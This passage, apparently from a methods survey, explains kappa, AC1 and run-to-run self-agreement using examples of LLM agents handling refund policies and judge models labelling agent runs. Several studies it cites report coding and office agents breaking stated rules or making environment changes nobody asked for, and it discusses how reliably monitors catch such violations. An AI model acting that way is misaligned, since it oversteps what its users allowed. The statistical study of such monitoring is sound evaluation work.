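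The objection applies even more strongly to language models. A model's output varies because the program picks each piece of text at random from several likely continuations. But the request and the policy determine which continuations are likely, so the probabilities of a refund and a denial are not the same for every request.

Defenders of kappa can accept all this, because its zero point doesn't require anyone to guess. It is the agreement that would remain if the researcher shuffled each model's decisions among the requests, keeping the outcome shares the same but removing the link to the individual customer. This reference point is valid however the models reached their decisions. But the defence doesn't support the common description of kappa as "real" agreement with the lucky matches taken out, because no particular match in the table is a lucky one.

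Kappa is harder to interpret when agents follow a policy that partly determines their outcome shares. Suppose the policy tells agents to refund whenever they are in doubt, and two models obey. Both refund often, so they often agree. Kappa treats much of this agreement as expected by chance, even though it arises because the models interpret the same instruction in the same way. A table of their decisions can't distinguish them from two models that would refund most requests under any policy. Running the scenarios again without the instruction would show whether the shares change. Without such a test, raw agreement may overstate the policy's effect and kappa may understate it, so it makes sense to report both along with the outcome shares.

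In content analysis, showing that agreement exceeds chance means little, because trained raters are expected to agree much more than that. Artstein and Poesio note that Cohen called it trivial. It isn't trivial for agents given ambiguous requests. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 matched hardly more often than the pooled shares would produce by chance, and whether they agree beyond chance at all is an open question.

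### Verbal scales and thresholds

Since a kappa of 0.37 has no obvious meaning, researchers often translate it into words. The most familiar scale comes from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

| Kappa | Strength of agreement |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
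| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch offered no evidence for these boundaries, which they called "clearly arbitrary" and presented as benchmarks for discussing one example. In that example, a neurologist from Winnipeg and another from New Orleans reviewed the records of patients with suspected multiple sclerosis, and each sorted the patients into four classes, from certain to doubtful or absent. They agreed on 43% of 149 patients in Winnipeg (kappa 0.208) and 48% of 69 patients in New Orleans (kappa 0.297), and both kappas count as "fair".

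The label depends heavily on what counts as a disagreement. When Landis and Koch accepted neighbouring diagnoses, such as "certain" and "probable", as agreement throughout the scale, kappa for the same diagnoses rose from "fair" to 0.596 ("moderate") for the Winnipeg patients and 0.789 ("substantial") for those in New Orleans. The change is smaller for the table of 100 return requests, where kappa rises from 0.37 ("fair") to 0.41 ("moderate") when escalation is treated as halfway between refund and denial.

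Content analysts use stricter limits. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff proposed in 1980 that values above 0.8 indicate good reliability and that values between 0.67 and 0.8 allow tentative conclusions. He originally described the lower limit as "highly tentative and cautious", and in 2004 he called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". By these rules, the judges in *Lumen-bench*, whose agreement Landis and Koch would call substantial, support only tentative conclusions, although with a sample of 607 responses the true value could be above or below 0.8. The alpha of 0.41 among the six models in the simulated crises, which Landis and Koch would call "moderate", would be too low even for tentative conclusions.

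It probably shouldn't fail, because the thresholds were set for a different task. In content analysis, several people usually code a small sample, and then one person codes each of the remaining items. High agreement on the sample is the only assurance that a different coder would have produced much the same data. Landis and Koch likewise treated differences between observers as measurement error. In both settings, the categories are meant to record something about the patient or the text, so a disagreement means that at least one record is unreliable.

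The crisis simulations and DRIP-R record choices instead. If a policy allows both a refund and a denial, two agents can disagree without either making an error. A kappa of 0.2 on such scenarios would be a finding about the agents, whereas the same value on a set of coded newspaper articles would invalidate the data.

Conversely, a kappa high enough for content analysis may be too low for customers. Two models with DRIP-R's pooled outcome shares and a kappa of 0.8 would give different outcomes to 16% of customers. Whether a shop can accept that depends on how much money is involved and how easily a customer can appeal.

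## Why kappa can be low when raters mostly agree

Kappa can be low even when two raters give the same answer in most cases. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme in which the company behind an AI agent deposits money and pays users when the agent breaks a stated rule. To test the scheme on a set of office tasks, such as sharing files and archiving chat channels, three models labelled whether each run had broken a rule, and the majority decided. Two people also labelled a random sample of 30 runs, then discussed their differences until they agreed on a single set of labels. The models' majority labels matched the human labels on 24 of the 30 runs, or 80%, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.14.

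### One shared violation in thirty runs

The human baseline contains five violations, and the committee found one of them. Since there were six disagreements in total, the rest of the table follows:

| | Committee: violation | Committee: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: violation | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Humans: no violation | 2 | 23 | 25 |
| Total | 3 | 27 | 30 |

Chance agreement is (5/30 × 3/30) + (25/30 × 27/30) = 0.767, so kappa is (0.800 − 0.767) ÷ (1 − 0.767) = 0.14, as reported. Both raters call most runs clean, so they would agree on 23 of the 30 runs even if their labels were unrelated, one fewer than the 24 they agreed on.

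Kappa is also very sensitive to single runs here. If the humans mark five runs as violations and the committee marks three, kappa can only be −0.14, 0.14, 0.43 or 0.71, depending on whether they share zero, one, two or three of them. One more shared violation would have raised kappa from 0.14 to 0.43.

The two people had the same difficulty, though less severely. Before their discussion they agreed on 27 of 30 runs, with a kappa of 0.52. These figures fit only one table, in which both people marked two runs as violations and only one of them marked another three. The final baseline also has five violations, of which the committee found one. If the baseline consists of every run that either person marked, one person had found four of the five before the discussion and the other had found three.

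### A dominant outcome and unequal shares

In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two ways in which the raters' outcome shares affect kappa, and called them paradoxes. Byrt and colleagues separated the two effects in 1993. For two outcomes, let P be the share of cases where both raters choose the first outcome minus the share where both choose the second. Let B be the difference between the two raters' shares for the first outcome. Then:

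chance agreement = (1 + P² − B²) ÷ 2

In the table of 30 runs, P is (1 − 23) ÷ 30 = −0.73 and B is (5 − 3) ÷ 30 = 0.07. These values again give a chance agreement of 0.767.

When one outcome dominates, P² is large, which raises chance agreement and lowers kappa. This is called the prevalence effect. If the committee and the humans had still agreed on 24 runs, but 12 of these were violations and 12 were clean, kappa would have been 0.60 instead of 0.14. The effect is the same whichever outcome dominates. In simulated customer service, the committee found violations in 151 of 163 runs by one model, so clean runs were rare.

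When raters mark different shares of items as violations, chance agreement falls, so kappa is higher for the same observed agreement. This is known as the bias effect, and it is small in this table. Kappa would have been 0.20 if the humans alone had marked all six disputed items as violations, and 0.13 if each side had marked three.

But raters must also disagree on some runs when their shares are unequal. If the humans mark five runs and the committee marks three, at least two runs must receive different labels, so the raters can agree on at most 28 of the 30 runs. This limits kappa to (0.933 − 0.767) ÷ (1 − 0.767) = 0.71. With more than two outcomes, the highest possible agreement is the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two raters' shares.

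The maximum possible kappa can be much lower. When the generous model refunded 80 of 100 requests and the strict model refunded 40 of the same 100, their kappa of 0.29 was the highest possible for those refund rates, because the generous model refunded every request that the strict one did. The models may rank the requests identically by how much they deserve a refund and differ only in how deserving a request must be to get one.

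### Judges who rank alike and score differently

Scores from Mistral's model, one of the three judges of DRIP-R conversations, show the same effect on a five-point scale. Borkakoty and colleagues compared the judges by weighted kappa and by Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two judges rank the conversations in the same order, even if their scores differ. On policy adherence, Mistral and GPT-5.4 had a Spearman correlation of 0.51 but a weighted kappa of only 0.08. For GPT-5.4 and Claude, the correlation was 0.65 and the weighted kappa was 0.54.

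The weighted kappa used here counts disagreements by the square of their distance, so a gap of two points is four times as serious as a gap of one. It is equal to:

(2 × covariance) ÷ (variance of A + variance of B + squared difference between their means)

Mistral's average score was 4.63, about two points higher than GPT-5.4's. The square of this difference adds about 4.1 to the denominator of weighted kappa. If both judges' scores had a standard deviation of one point, weighted kappa would be only 0.33 even if the scores were perfectly correlated.

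Whether Mistral's leniency matters depends on how a shop uses the scores. A shop comparing how well two agents follow the policy could use Mistral's ranking, which is moderately close to the other judges' rankings. But if the shop reviewed every conversation that scored below 3, it would review fewer than a fifth of the conversations using Mistral's scores, whereas GPT-5.4's average score is below 3. Mistral's leniency also depends on what it is scoring. For how well the conversation served the customer's and the company's interests, the correlation and weighted kappa between Mistral and Claude were both 0.63, the highest of any pair.

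### Three ways to get a higher number

Researchers who get a low kappa despite high agreement often report a different coefficient, such as Byrt and colleagues' prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa, which sets both P and B to zero. Chance agreement is then always 0.5, so the coefficient for the 30 runs is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.60. With two outcomes, this is the same as Bennett's S. As *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) points out, it depends only on the observed agreement, so it adds no information beyond the 80%.

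Another option is to divide kappa by its maximum, which gives 0.14 ÷ 0.71 = 0.20. By chance, the two raters would share half a violation on average, and they could share at most three. They shared one, which is a fifth of the way from 0.5 to 3. Dividing by the maximum helps show whether two raters differ only in strictness, but it doesn't penalize that difference. The generous and strict models would score a perfect 1, even though they would make different decisions for 40 of 100 customers.

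The most popular alternative to kappa is AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet introduced in 2001. For two outcomes, AC1 calculates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of labels given to one outcome, averaged across the raters. The humans and the committee marked 8 violations in 60 labels, so q is 0.133 and chance agreement is 0.231. Observed agreement is 0.800, so AC1 is (0.800 − 0.231) ÷ (1 − 0.231) = 0.74.

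Gwet assumes that raters guess only in difficult cases, and that a sample with nearly all its labels in one category probably contains few such cases. As one outcome becomes more dominant, chance agreement therefore falls towards zero in AC1 but rises towards one in kappa. AC1's chance term still depends on the outcome shares, although *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* describes it as independent of them.

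On the scale of Landis and Koch, agreement on the same 30 runs is "slight" by kappa, "moderate" by the adjusted kappa and "substantial" by AC1. A useful test is to replace the committee with a program that labels every run "no violation":

| | Committee | Program that never finds a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the humans | 80% | 83% |
| Kappa | 0.14 | 0 |
| Adjusted kappa | 0.60 | 0.67 |
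| AC1 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Violations found | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The program scores higher than the committee on raw agreement, the adjusted kappa and AC1, even though it is useless for finding violations. The committee does better only on kappa and the number of violations found, and not by much on either.

The right figure depends on the question. The 80% measures how often the committee gives a run the same label as the humans. Kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds what their label shares alone would produce. The committee found one in five violations, which neither 0.60 nor 0.74 indicates. This is the most important figure because the scheme exists to compensate users whose agent broke a rule.

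The committee labelled eight of the 60 runs as violations, and the scheme's automatic checks detected three of those. If the committee misses most of the violations that people find, we can't tell much from that detection rate about how well the scheme would detect the rest. Five violations are too few to know how many the committee usually misses, and not every difference between the committee's labels and the humans' is a clear mistake. In one run, the agent reread a document several times around a single edit. The humans counted this as breaking a rule against repeating identical requests, which Hua and colleagues think was meant for agents stuck in a loop.

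### The case for AC1 and the case against

AC1's supporters argue that kappa is too unstable when one outcome dominates. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) describes simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao, in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. The three researchers recommend AC1 for small samples with very uneven outcomes. The 30 runs are such a sample. If the committee had found two of the five violations instead of one, and still marked three runs, kappa would have risen from 0.14 to 0.43, but AC1 only from 0.74 to 0.83.

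A low kappa can also give the wrong impression of the raters. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators gave almost every summary of a legal issue a 4 or a 5, and kappa varied widely and was sometimes negative. On a task where they counted items and the counts were well spread, weighted kappa was between 0.85 and 0.91, so the annotators weren't careless in general. The summaries were too similar in quality to show whether they could tell good from bad.

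*Multi-Label Agreement* cites Vach and Gerke, who argue that AC1 can't simply replace kappa, because it uses a different model of chance and so measures something else. AC1 is stable in the 30 runs mainly because the 23 clean runs dominate it. It is a poor choice if the violations are what matter, because it barely changes when the committee finds two violations instead of one.

When one outcome is very common, AC1 is close to the raw agreement. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a test of video models, had a second annotator repeat its quality checks, most of which ended in "acceptable". Agreement of 90% on animal videos gave an AC1 of 0.885, and 95% on sports gave 0.947. Like the percentages, these values show that the annotators rarely disagreed, but not whether the second annotator would have rejected the same videos as the first.

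Researchers increasingly report several coefficients together. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of agreement measures for language data, notes that recent studies with extremely uneven classes report AC1 alongside kappa. This is better than choosing whichever is higher, but it doesn't explain why the two differ. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators judged whether answers were complete and said yes only 11.8% of the time. Kappa was 0.41 and AC1 was 0.85. These figures imply that two annotators agreed on about 88% of answers overall. They also imply that when one annotator said yes, another said yes only about 48% of the time, compared with 93% for no, and this difference explains why kappa was so much lower than AC1.

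### When one rater never varies

Kappa is zero whenever one rater gives every case the same label and the other does not. If a model always answers yes, its agreement with another model equals the other model's share of yes answers, and chance agreement also equals that share.

This explains much of the low agreement in a study of medical chatbots. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, had three small open models label chatbots' answers to simulated mental-health patients. Kappa averaged 0.118 over all pairs of models and three yes-or-no questions. The results for two of the questions were:

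| Models | Does the answer suggest managing at home? | Does it suggest a test or a specialist? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Olmo | 31.1% agreement, kappa 0.000 | 97.6%, kappa 0.000 |
| Llama and Qwen | 24.7%, kappa 0.000 | 96.2%, kappa 0.000 |
| Olmo and Qwen | 79.0%, kappa 0.480 | 96.2%, kappa 0.375 |

Llama's kappa with both other models is zero, whether they agree on a quarter of the answers or on nearly all of them. The figures are consistent with Llama always answering yes to the question about managing at home and always answering no to the one about tests and specialists. Under that assumption, Olmo said yes to the first question for 31.1% of the answers and Qwen for 24.7%. Those shares, with 79% agreement between Olmo and Qwen, give a kappa of 0.480. The same calculation for the second question gives 0.375. Both match the published values.

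The average of 0.118 therefore combines one model that didn't distinguish between answers on these questions with two models that agreed moderately. A researcher should drop Llama as a judge, which isn't clear from the average alone. Even so, Liu and colleagues have reason to warn against relying on a single judge. According to Olmo's judgments of one set of answers, patients who gave few details were told to see a doctor more often than patients who gave many. Qwen's judgments showed the reverse, and both differences were statistically significant.

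An annotator who always chooses the same label gives no evidence of being able to recognise when the other label applies. Papers often treat the resulting kappas of zero as a defect of the statistic. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) calls its kappas "heavily deflated", including some of 0.000 where one annotator used only one label, though the annotators may well have agreed on nearly everything.

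If both raters give every case the same label, kappa is undefined because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes. The raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for the other. Kappa can be zero in the first case but not in the second, because with complete agreement it is 1 if the raters used more than one label and undefined if they used only one.

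### Rare violations by coding agents

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents do things nobody asked for. Judge models read each run's log and label behaviours such as unnecessary changes to the computing environment (for example, installing packages) and wasted resources (for example, repeating a failing command). To check the judges, three people labelled 200 runs and settled disagreements by majority vote.

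Kappa was close to zero for all three judges on both kinds of violation, although Claude agreed with the people on 98% of runs. Do and colleagues attribute this largely to the prevalence effect. The published percentages and kappas are precise enough to recover the underlying counts, if they all refer to the same 200 runs:

| Violation | Judge | Agreement | Kappa | Runs the judge flagged | Flagged by the people too |
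|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment (people flagged 1 run) | Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5% | −0.01 | 14 | 0 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% | −0.01 | 3 | 0 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.0% | −0.01 | 51 | 0 |
| Resources (people flagged 3 runs) | Gemini 3 Flash | 93.5% | −0.02 | 10 | 0 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% | −0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% | 0.01 | 105 | 2 |

On the two rare violations, Gemini and Claude never flagged a run that the people had flagged, so kappas around zero describe their performance accurately. By contrast, Claude's AC1 for changing the environment would be 0.98. Rarity doesn't explain DeepSeek's results either, since it flagged more than half of all runs for wasting resources and a quarter for changing the environment.

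With only one violation of one kind and three of the other, the sample is too small to estimate what proportion of real violations the judges would catch. But Gemini, which Do and colleagues chose as the judge for the whole benchmark, falsely flagged 14 of the 199 runs (7%) in which people saw no environment violation. A judge with that error rate would report violations in about 7% of runs by an agent that never commits any. On code-writing tasks, the benchmark reports environment violations in 10% of runs for one agent and 3% for another. False alarms could account for much of these figures, but hardly for the benchmark's highest, 53%. Do and colleagues also found that disagreements were concentrated in runs with exceptionally long logs, so the error rate may differ between tasks.

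A dominant outcome doesn't always make kappa low. The judges also checked whether the agent had read the right files, and the human raters found a violation in about one run in seven. Gemini agreed with them on 96.5% of runs, with a kappa of 0.85.

### Kappas from different sets of scenarios

Since kappa depends on how common each outcome is, the same rater can receive very different values on different scenarios. Imagine a monitor that flags 80% of runs with a violation and 5% of clean runs. In this constructed example, it checks three sets of 1,000 runs:

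| Violations in the set | Violations caught | False alarms | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 25 | 87.5% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 93.5% | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 16 | 49 | 94.7% | 0.36 | 0.94 |

The monitor flags the same share of violations in all three sets, and the same share of clean runs, yet kappa falls by half while AC1 and raw agreement rise. A researcher who tested three identical monitors, each on a different set, could therefore rank them in one order by kappa and in the opposite order by AC1.

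The fall in kappa reflects a real drop in the monitor's usefulness to anyone who has to follow up its flags. When only 20 runs contain a violation, 49 of the 65 flags are false. Kappa depends on both the monitor and the set of runs, so it can't be used to compare monitors tested on different sets.

In extreme cases, kappa is not meaningful. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) had five judge models classify prompts from several collections as requests for code or for knowledge. The judges' consensus was "code" for all 320 prompts in one collection, with average agreement of 98.9%, and for all 160 in another, with average agreement of 85.0%. *Code as a Weapon* marks the kappas for these collections as unreliable and recommends raw agreement instead. Raw agreement measures how often the judges gave the same answer, but a collection that contains only requests for code can't be used to test whether they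 would recognise a request for knowledge.

The same problem affects comparisons between policies. If models have a kappa of 0.5 under a returns policy and 0.3 under an airline's, the reason may be that the airline's scenarios lead to the same outcome more often, not that its policy is harder to apply. Two models' agreement with a third can be compared fairly on the same scenarios, although how often each model chooses each outcome will still affect kappa.

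### What to report instead of one number

Researchers can avoid the problems with each coefficient by publishing the table they calculated it from. For two raters and two outcomes, the table has only four numbers. Readers can use it to calculate any coefficient and its maximum, and to see which disagreements occurred.

*Per-outcome agreement* summarises the table without letting a common outcome hide a rare one. It is twice the number of cases where both raters choose an outcome, divided by the total number of times that either of them chooses it:

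(2 × both choose it) ÷ (A's total + B's total)

In the 30 runs, per-outcome agreement is (2 × 1) ÷ (5 + 3) = 25% for violations and (2 × 23) ÷ (25 + 27) = 88% for clean runs. The measure does not correct for chance, and unrelated labels would give 12.5% for violations and 87% for clean runs. It also depends on how common an outcome is. For the monitor in the constructed example, per-outcome agreement on violations falls from 86% in the first set to 38% in the last.

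With more than two outcomes, per-outcome agreement shows where raters agree least. In the constructed table of 100 return requests, where kappa is 0.37, it is 63% for refunds, 60% for denials and 47% for escalations. Separating the decision to escalate from the decision to refund shows the same weakness.

The prevalence problem affects DRIP-R less, because full refunds, the most common outcome, make up only about a third of decisions, so its low agreement is not a side effect of one dominant outcome. But the published percentages are consistent with a wide range of values for its Fleiss' kappa. An appendix with six 49-cell tables, one for each pair of models, would give the exact value.

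## Random variation: rerunning a model and sampling scenarios

A table of outcomes usually records one run per model and scenario. Running the same models again would change some cells, and using a different set of scenarios would give a different table. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these two sources of variation prediction noise and data noise. More runs reduce prediction noise but not data noise, which only more scenarios can reduce.

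### How often a model repeats its own decision

*Self-agreement* is the pairwise agreement between repeated runs of the same model on the same scenario. Borkakoty and colleagues measured it by running each of their four models three times on the subsample of 98 DRIP-R scenarios. They also broke the rates down by the main type of ambiguity in the policy, such as a vague term or a missing condition:

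| Model | Self-agreement | Lowest and highest of the five ambiguity types |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.5% | 60.0% and 80.0% |
| Qwen | 46.7% | 30.3% and 52.4% |
| GPT-5 | 34.2% | 25.6% and 42.6% |
| GPT-OSS | 28.6% | 20.0% and 35.0% |

If GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, handled the same customer's case twice, the two outcomes would match about 30% of the time. Two decisions drawn independently at random from DRIP-R's pooled outcome shares would match 20% of the time. If those shares hold for GPT-OSS, kappa between its runs is about 0.1.

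GPT-4.1 is much more consistent, partly because it favours one outcome. A model that gave every customer a full refund would have a self-agreement of 100%. Borkakoty and colleagues report a kappa of 0.47 between GPT-4.1's runs. With its self-agreement of 69.5%, that implies a chance agreement of 42%, twice the pooled figure. A single outcome must therefore make up between 42% and 65% of its decisions.

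These rates are best compared with the pairwise rates between models on the same 98 scenarios, such as 21.1% for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and 41.7% for GPT-4.1 and Qwen. Comparing them with the 4.2% of scenarios on which all four models agreed would be misleading, because two runs are far more likely to match than four.

The choice of return requests also lowers self-agreement. Borkakoty and colleagues started with 60 candidates and kept all 35 for which a model gave at least one differing answer in three runs, but only five of the 25 for which it gave the same answer each time. Unstable requests made up 58% of the candidates but 88% of the benchmark. Self-agreement is therefore probably higher on ordinary returns, and it may also be higher on ambiguous returns that were not selected this way.

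### Splitting disagreement into instability and systematic difference

Two models that vary from run to run will often disagree even if they behave identically. To separate this from a real difference between them, suppose that on a given scenario model A chooses outcome k with probability pₖ and model B chooses it with probability qₖ. Two runs of A agree with probability Σpₖ², two runs of B with probability Σqₖ², and one run of each with probability Σpₖqₖ. Expanding the squared distance between the two sets of probabilities gives:

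Σ(pₖ − qₖ)² = Σpₖ² + Σqₖ² − 2Σpₖqₖ

Rearranging this and averaging over all scenarios leads to:

cross-model disagreement = average self-disagreement + ½ × mean squared distance

Self-disagreement, the disagreement that comes from instability alone, is one minus self-agreement, averaged here over the two models. The other term, the distance, is zero only if both models have the same probabilities on every scenario. A researcher can't observe those probabilities, but can measure the disagreement between the models and subtract self-disagreement to get the distance.

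When rerun, GPT-4.1 disagrees with itself 30.5% of the time and GPT-5 65.8%, an average of 48.2%. The two models disagree with each other 78.9% of the time, so about 30.8 points of that disagreement are systematic.

| Models compared | Disagreement | From instability | From systematic difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | 78.9 | 48.2 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4.1 and Qwen | 58.3 | 41.9 | 16.4 |
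| Qwen with GPT-5 and with GPT-OSS (average) | 80.8 | 61.0 | 19.9 |

The figures are percentage points, and the parts may not add up exactly because of rounding. The last row follows from the 26.7% average for pairs of models from different developers. OpenAI made every model except Qwen, so these are the three pairs that include Qwen. The two without GPT-4.1 average about 19%.

Instability accounts for most of the disagreement in every row, from 61% for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to 75% in the last row. If a firm compared one run of each model and attributed every mismatch to a difference between the models, it would be wrong about most of them.

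The systematic part still matters, and its size is easy to underestimate because models that spread their probabilities widely can't be very far apart. It can't exceed the two models' average self-agreement, a limit it would reach only if they never chose the same outcome on any scenario. The systematic part is 31 points out of a possible 52 for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and 16 out of a possible 58 for GPT-4.1 and Qwen. GPT-4.1 is therefore much closer to Qwen than to GPT-5, its successor. The split doesn't show why the models differ. One may read a clause differently, ask different questions or grant more refunds.

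The calculation works only if self-agreement comes from pairs of separate runs. If a researcher estimated the probabilities from three runs and added up their squares, each run would also count as agreeing with itself, and three different outcomes would give a self-agreement of one third instead of zero.

In the airline version of DRIP-R, three runs of GPT-4.1 gave differing outcomes in 16 of 100 scenarios, compared with 46 for GPT-5. When three runs are not unanimous, either two or all three pairs of runs disagree, so the average self-disagreement across the two models is between 21% and 31%. The models disagreed with each other on 47% of scenarios. If that figure is also an average over runs, between 16 and 26 percentage points of it are systematic.

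### The highest agreement that unstable models can reach

Self-agreement also sets a ceiling on agreement between models. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums of products:

cross-model agreement ≤ √(self-agreement of A × self-agreement of B)

This ceiling is √(0.695 × 0.342), or 49%, for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and 57% for GPT-4.1 and Qwen. Their actual agreement is 43% and 73% of these ceilings, respectively. The ceilings are slightly too high, because two models reach them only if they have identical probabilities on every scenario, which would also make their self-agreement identical.

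When rerun, GPT-5 agrees with itself on 34.2% of these scenarios, so even a perfectly stable model could match it on at most √0.342, or 58%. If a company required 80% agreement before replacing GPT-5, it would reject every possible successor, as well as GPT-5 itself.

A stable model can agree with an unstable one more often than the unstable one agrees with itself. If model A always refunds a certain request and model B refunds it 60% of the time and otherwise denies it, A and B agree 60% of the time, while two runs of B agree only 52% of the time.

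The inequality also implies that two models can have high agreement only if both are stable. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran letter-choosing simulations with Gemini, then gave 240 of the decisions to two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as Gemini in 95.4% of them. If this rate is accurate, each model's self-agreement must be at least 0.954², or about 91%. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert suggest that the remaining disagreement comes from random sampling or from cases in which several letters had similar support. Rerunning both models would show how much of it comes from instability.

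### Temperature, majority votes and fixed conversations

Temperature is the setting that controls how often a language model produces less likely text. DRIP-R's agents ran at 0.7, and the simulated customer, GPT-4o mini, ran at 0.8. A lower temperature would raise self-agreement but could exaggerate the differences between models. Suppose one model refunds a request with probability 55% and another with probability 45%, and both otherwise deny it. They agree 49.5% of the time, and nearly all their disagreement comes from instability. If a temperature of zero made each model always choose its more likely outcome, they would disagree every time. All of that disagreement would be systematic, so a small difference in probability would look like two opposite readings of the policy.

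According to Wang, lowering the temperature and fixing the random seed are both brittle, because they work only for exactly the same model. Averaging the results of many runs avoids this problem and doesn't change the expected value.

Taking a majority vote over several runs shifts results in the same direction as lowering the temperature. Two models that each refund a request 60% of the time agree on 52% of single runs, on 57% of majority votes over five runs, and almost always if each vote covers several hundred runs. Agreement between majority votes is the right measure if a firm will use such votes in practice. Voting is easy when the agent decides from a written file, but impractical when each run requires a separate conversation with the same customer.

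Voting can also hide cases where a model has no clear preference. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* took the most common of five answers as each model's decision in a game and broke ties by choosing the smallest number or the alphabetically first option. For Qwen3-30B, no answer had a majority in 21.6% of scenarios, so the tie-breaking rule may have determined some of its recorded decisions.

Part of the instability in DRIP-R comes from the simulated customer, who may phrase a complaint differently or give up sooner. Borkakoty and colleagues note that isolating the agent's share would require replaying fixed customer turns. That is hard for a whole conversation, because a recorded answer no longer fits once the agent asks a different question. Runs can also diverge early. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes an experiment in which identical runs of coding agents did so within the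 first few percent of their text.

A researcher could instead freeze a conversation just before the decision and have the model decide ten times from there. This would measure how stable the decision is when the facts are fixed. A second model could also decide from the same frozen conversation. The test would leave out the questions each agent chooses to ask, which are part of how it handles a case. Ordinary self-agreement is more relevant to a shop, since real customers also describe the same problem in different ways.

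### Self-agreement in other studies

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* ran its models at a temperature of 1.0 and published how many of the five answers matched. These figures can be converted into pairwise self-agreement. Five identical answers form ten agreeing pairs out of ten, and four identical answers form six. When only three match, three or four pairs agree, depending on whether the other two answers are the same, so most of the results are ranges:

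| Model | All five identical | No majority | Implied self-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.7% | 0.4% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.8% | 1.3% | 92–93% |
| GPT-5 | 61.4% | 4.9% | 77–79% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 45.4% | 16.7% | 62–68% |
| Qwen3-30B | 22.2% | 21.6% | 46–54% |

GPT-5 repeated its choice more than twice as often in these games as in DRIP-R. The games had complete rules and at most six options, and the model answered in a single message. Any of these differences could be responsible, so we can't treat self-agreement as a fixed property of a model.

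Self-agreement also depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), models played three versions of a game in which a predictable player loses. In one of the two roles, Qwen3.8 27B repeated its choice between 60% and 77% of the time when it answered immediately, but 99% of the time when it reasoned first. The ideal rate for that role was 50%, so high self-agreement was a weakness in the game, although it is desirable at a returns desk.

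Judge models, which label a fixed text, are usually more consistent. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) had models score an assistant's answers to 30 questions three times. Fleiss' kappa between the runs was 0.76 for GPT-5, 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.7, although a content filter blocked two of the questions for Claude. Human experts scored the answers to five questions twice and gave the same score in 82% of cases.

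Rerunning identical prompts doesn't capture all the variation that a firm would see in practice. In *DelegationBench*, the ten models each made the same decision in all five trials on 52.6% to 93.6% of scenarios, depending on the model. Presenting the same choice in a different format changed how often GPT-OSS-20B chose to act by up to 52.5 percentage points, compared with up to 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8. Models with more stable answers across trials tended to be less sensitive to format.

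### Stable averages and unstable decisions

A model's average score can stay almost the same from run to run while its individual decisions change. On 80 DRIP-R scenarios, GPT-5's average score for policy adherence was 2.94 out of 5, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 over three runs, even though two of its runs chose the same outcome only about a third of the time. The changes largely cancel out in the average over 80 scenarios, but a customer may still be refused a refund that another run would have granted.

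*Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, shows the same pattern. When an agent tried again, the share of the 80 test worlds it solved changed little, but which worlds it solved was less predictable. In the main results, with one attempt per agent and world, some agents seemed particularly good at certain worlds. For DeepSeek and Gemini, the variance between repeated attempts was 63% as large as this agent-specific variance, and for GPT and Claude it was larger. A single attempt is therefore weak evidence of whether a particular agent can solve a particular world.

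The balance is different in *Business Arena* (2026), where models trade in a simulated marketplace and are scored by their final net worth. Differences between models explain 64.8% of the variation in scores, and repeated runs of the same model account for the other 35.2%. The intraclass correlation, a related estimate of the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between models, gives a single run a reliability of 0.626. Averaging k runs divides the rerun variance by k, which raises the reliability to 0.83 for three runs and 0.94 for ten.

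The number of runs a researcher needs depends on the question. Three runs per scenario give a reasonable estimate of average self-agreement over many scenarios, but they can't show that a model is stable on any one of them. A model that refunds a request 60% of the time and otherwise denies it will make the same decision in all of three runs 28% of the time, and in all of ten runs less than 1% of the time. Detecting small differences between models takes many more runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* cites a calculation for 500 coding tasks in which detecting a 2-point improvement in the success rate requires about nine runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36.

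### The margin of error of kappa

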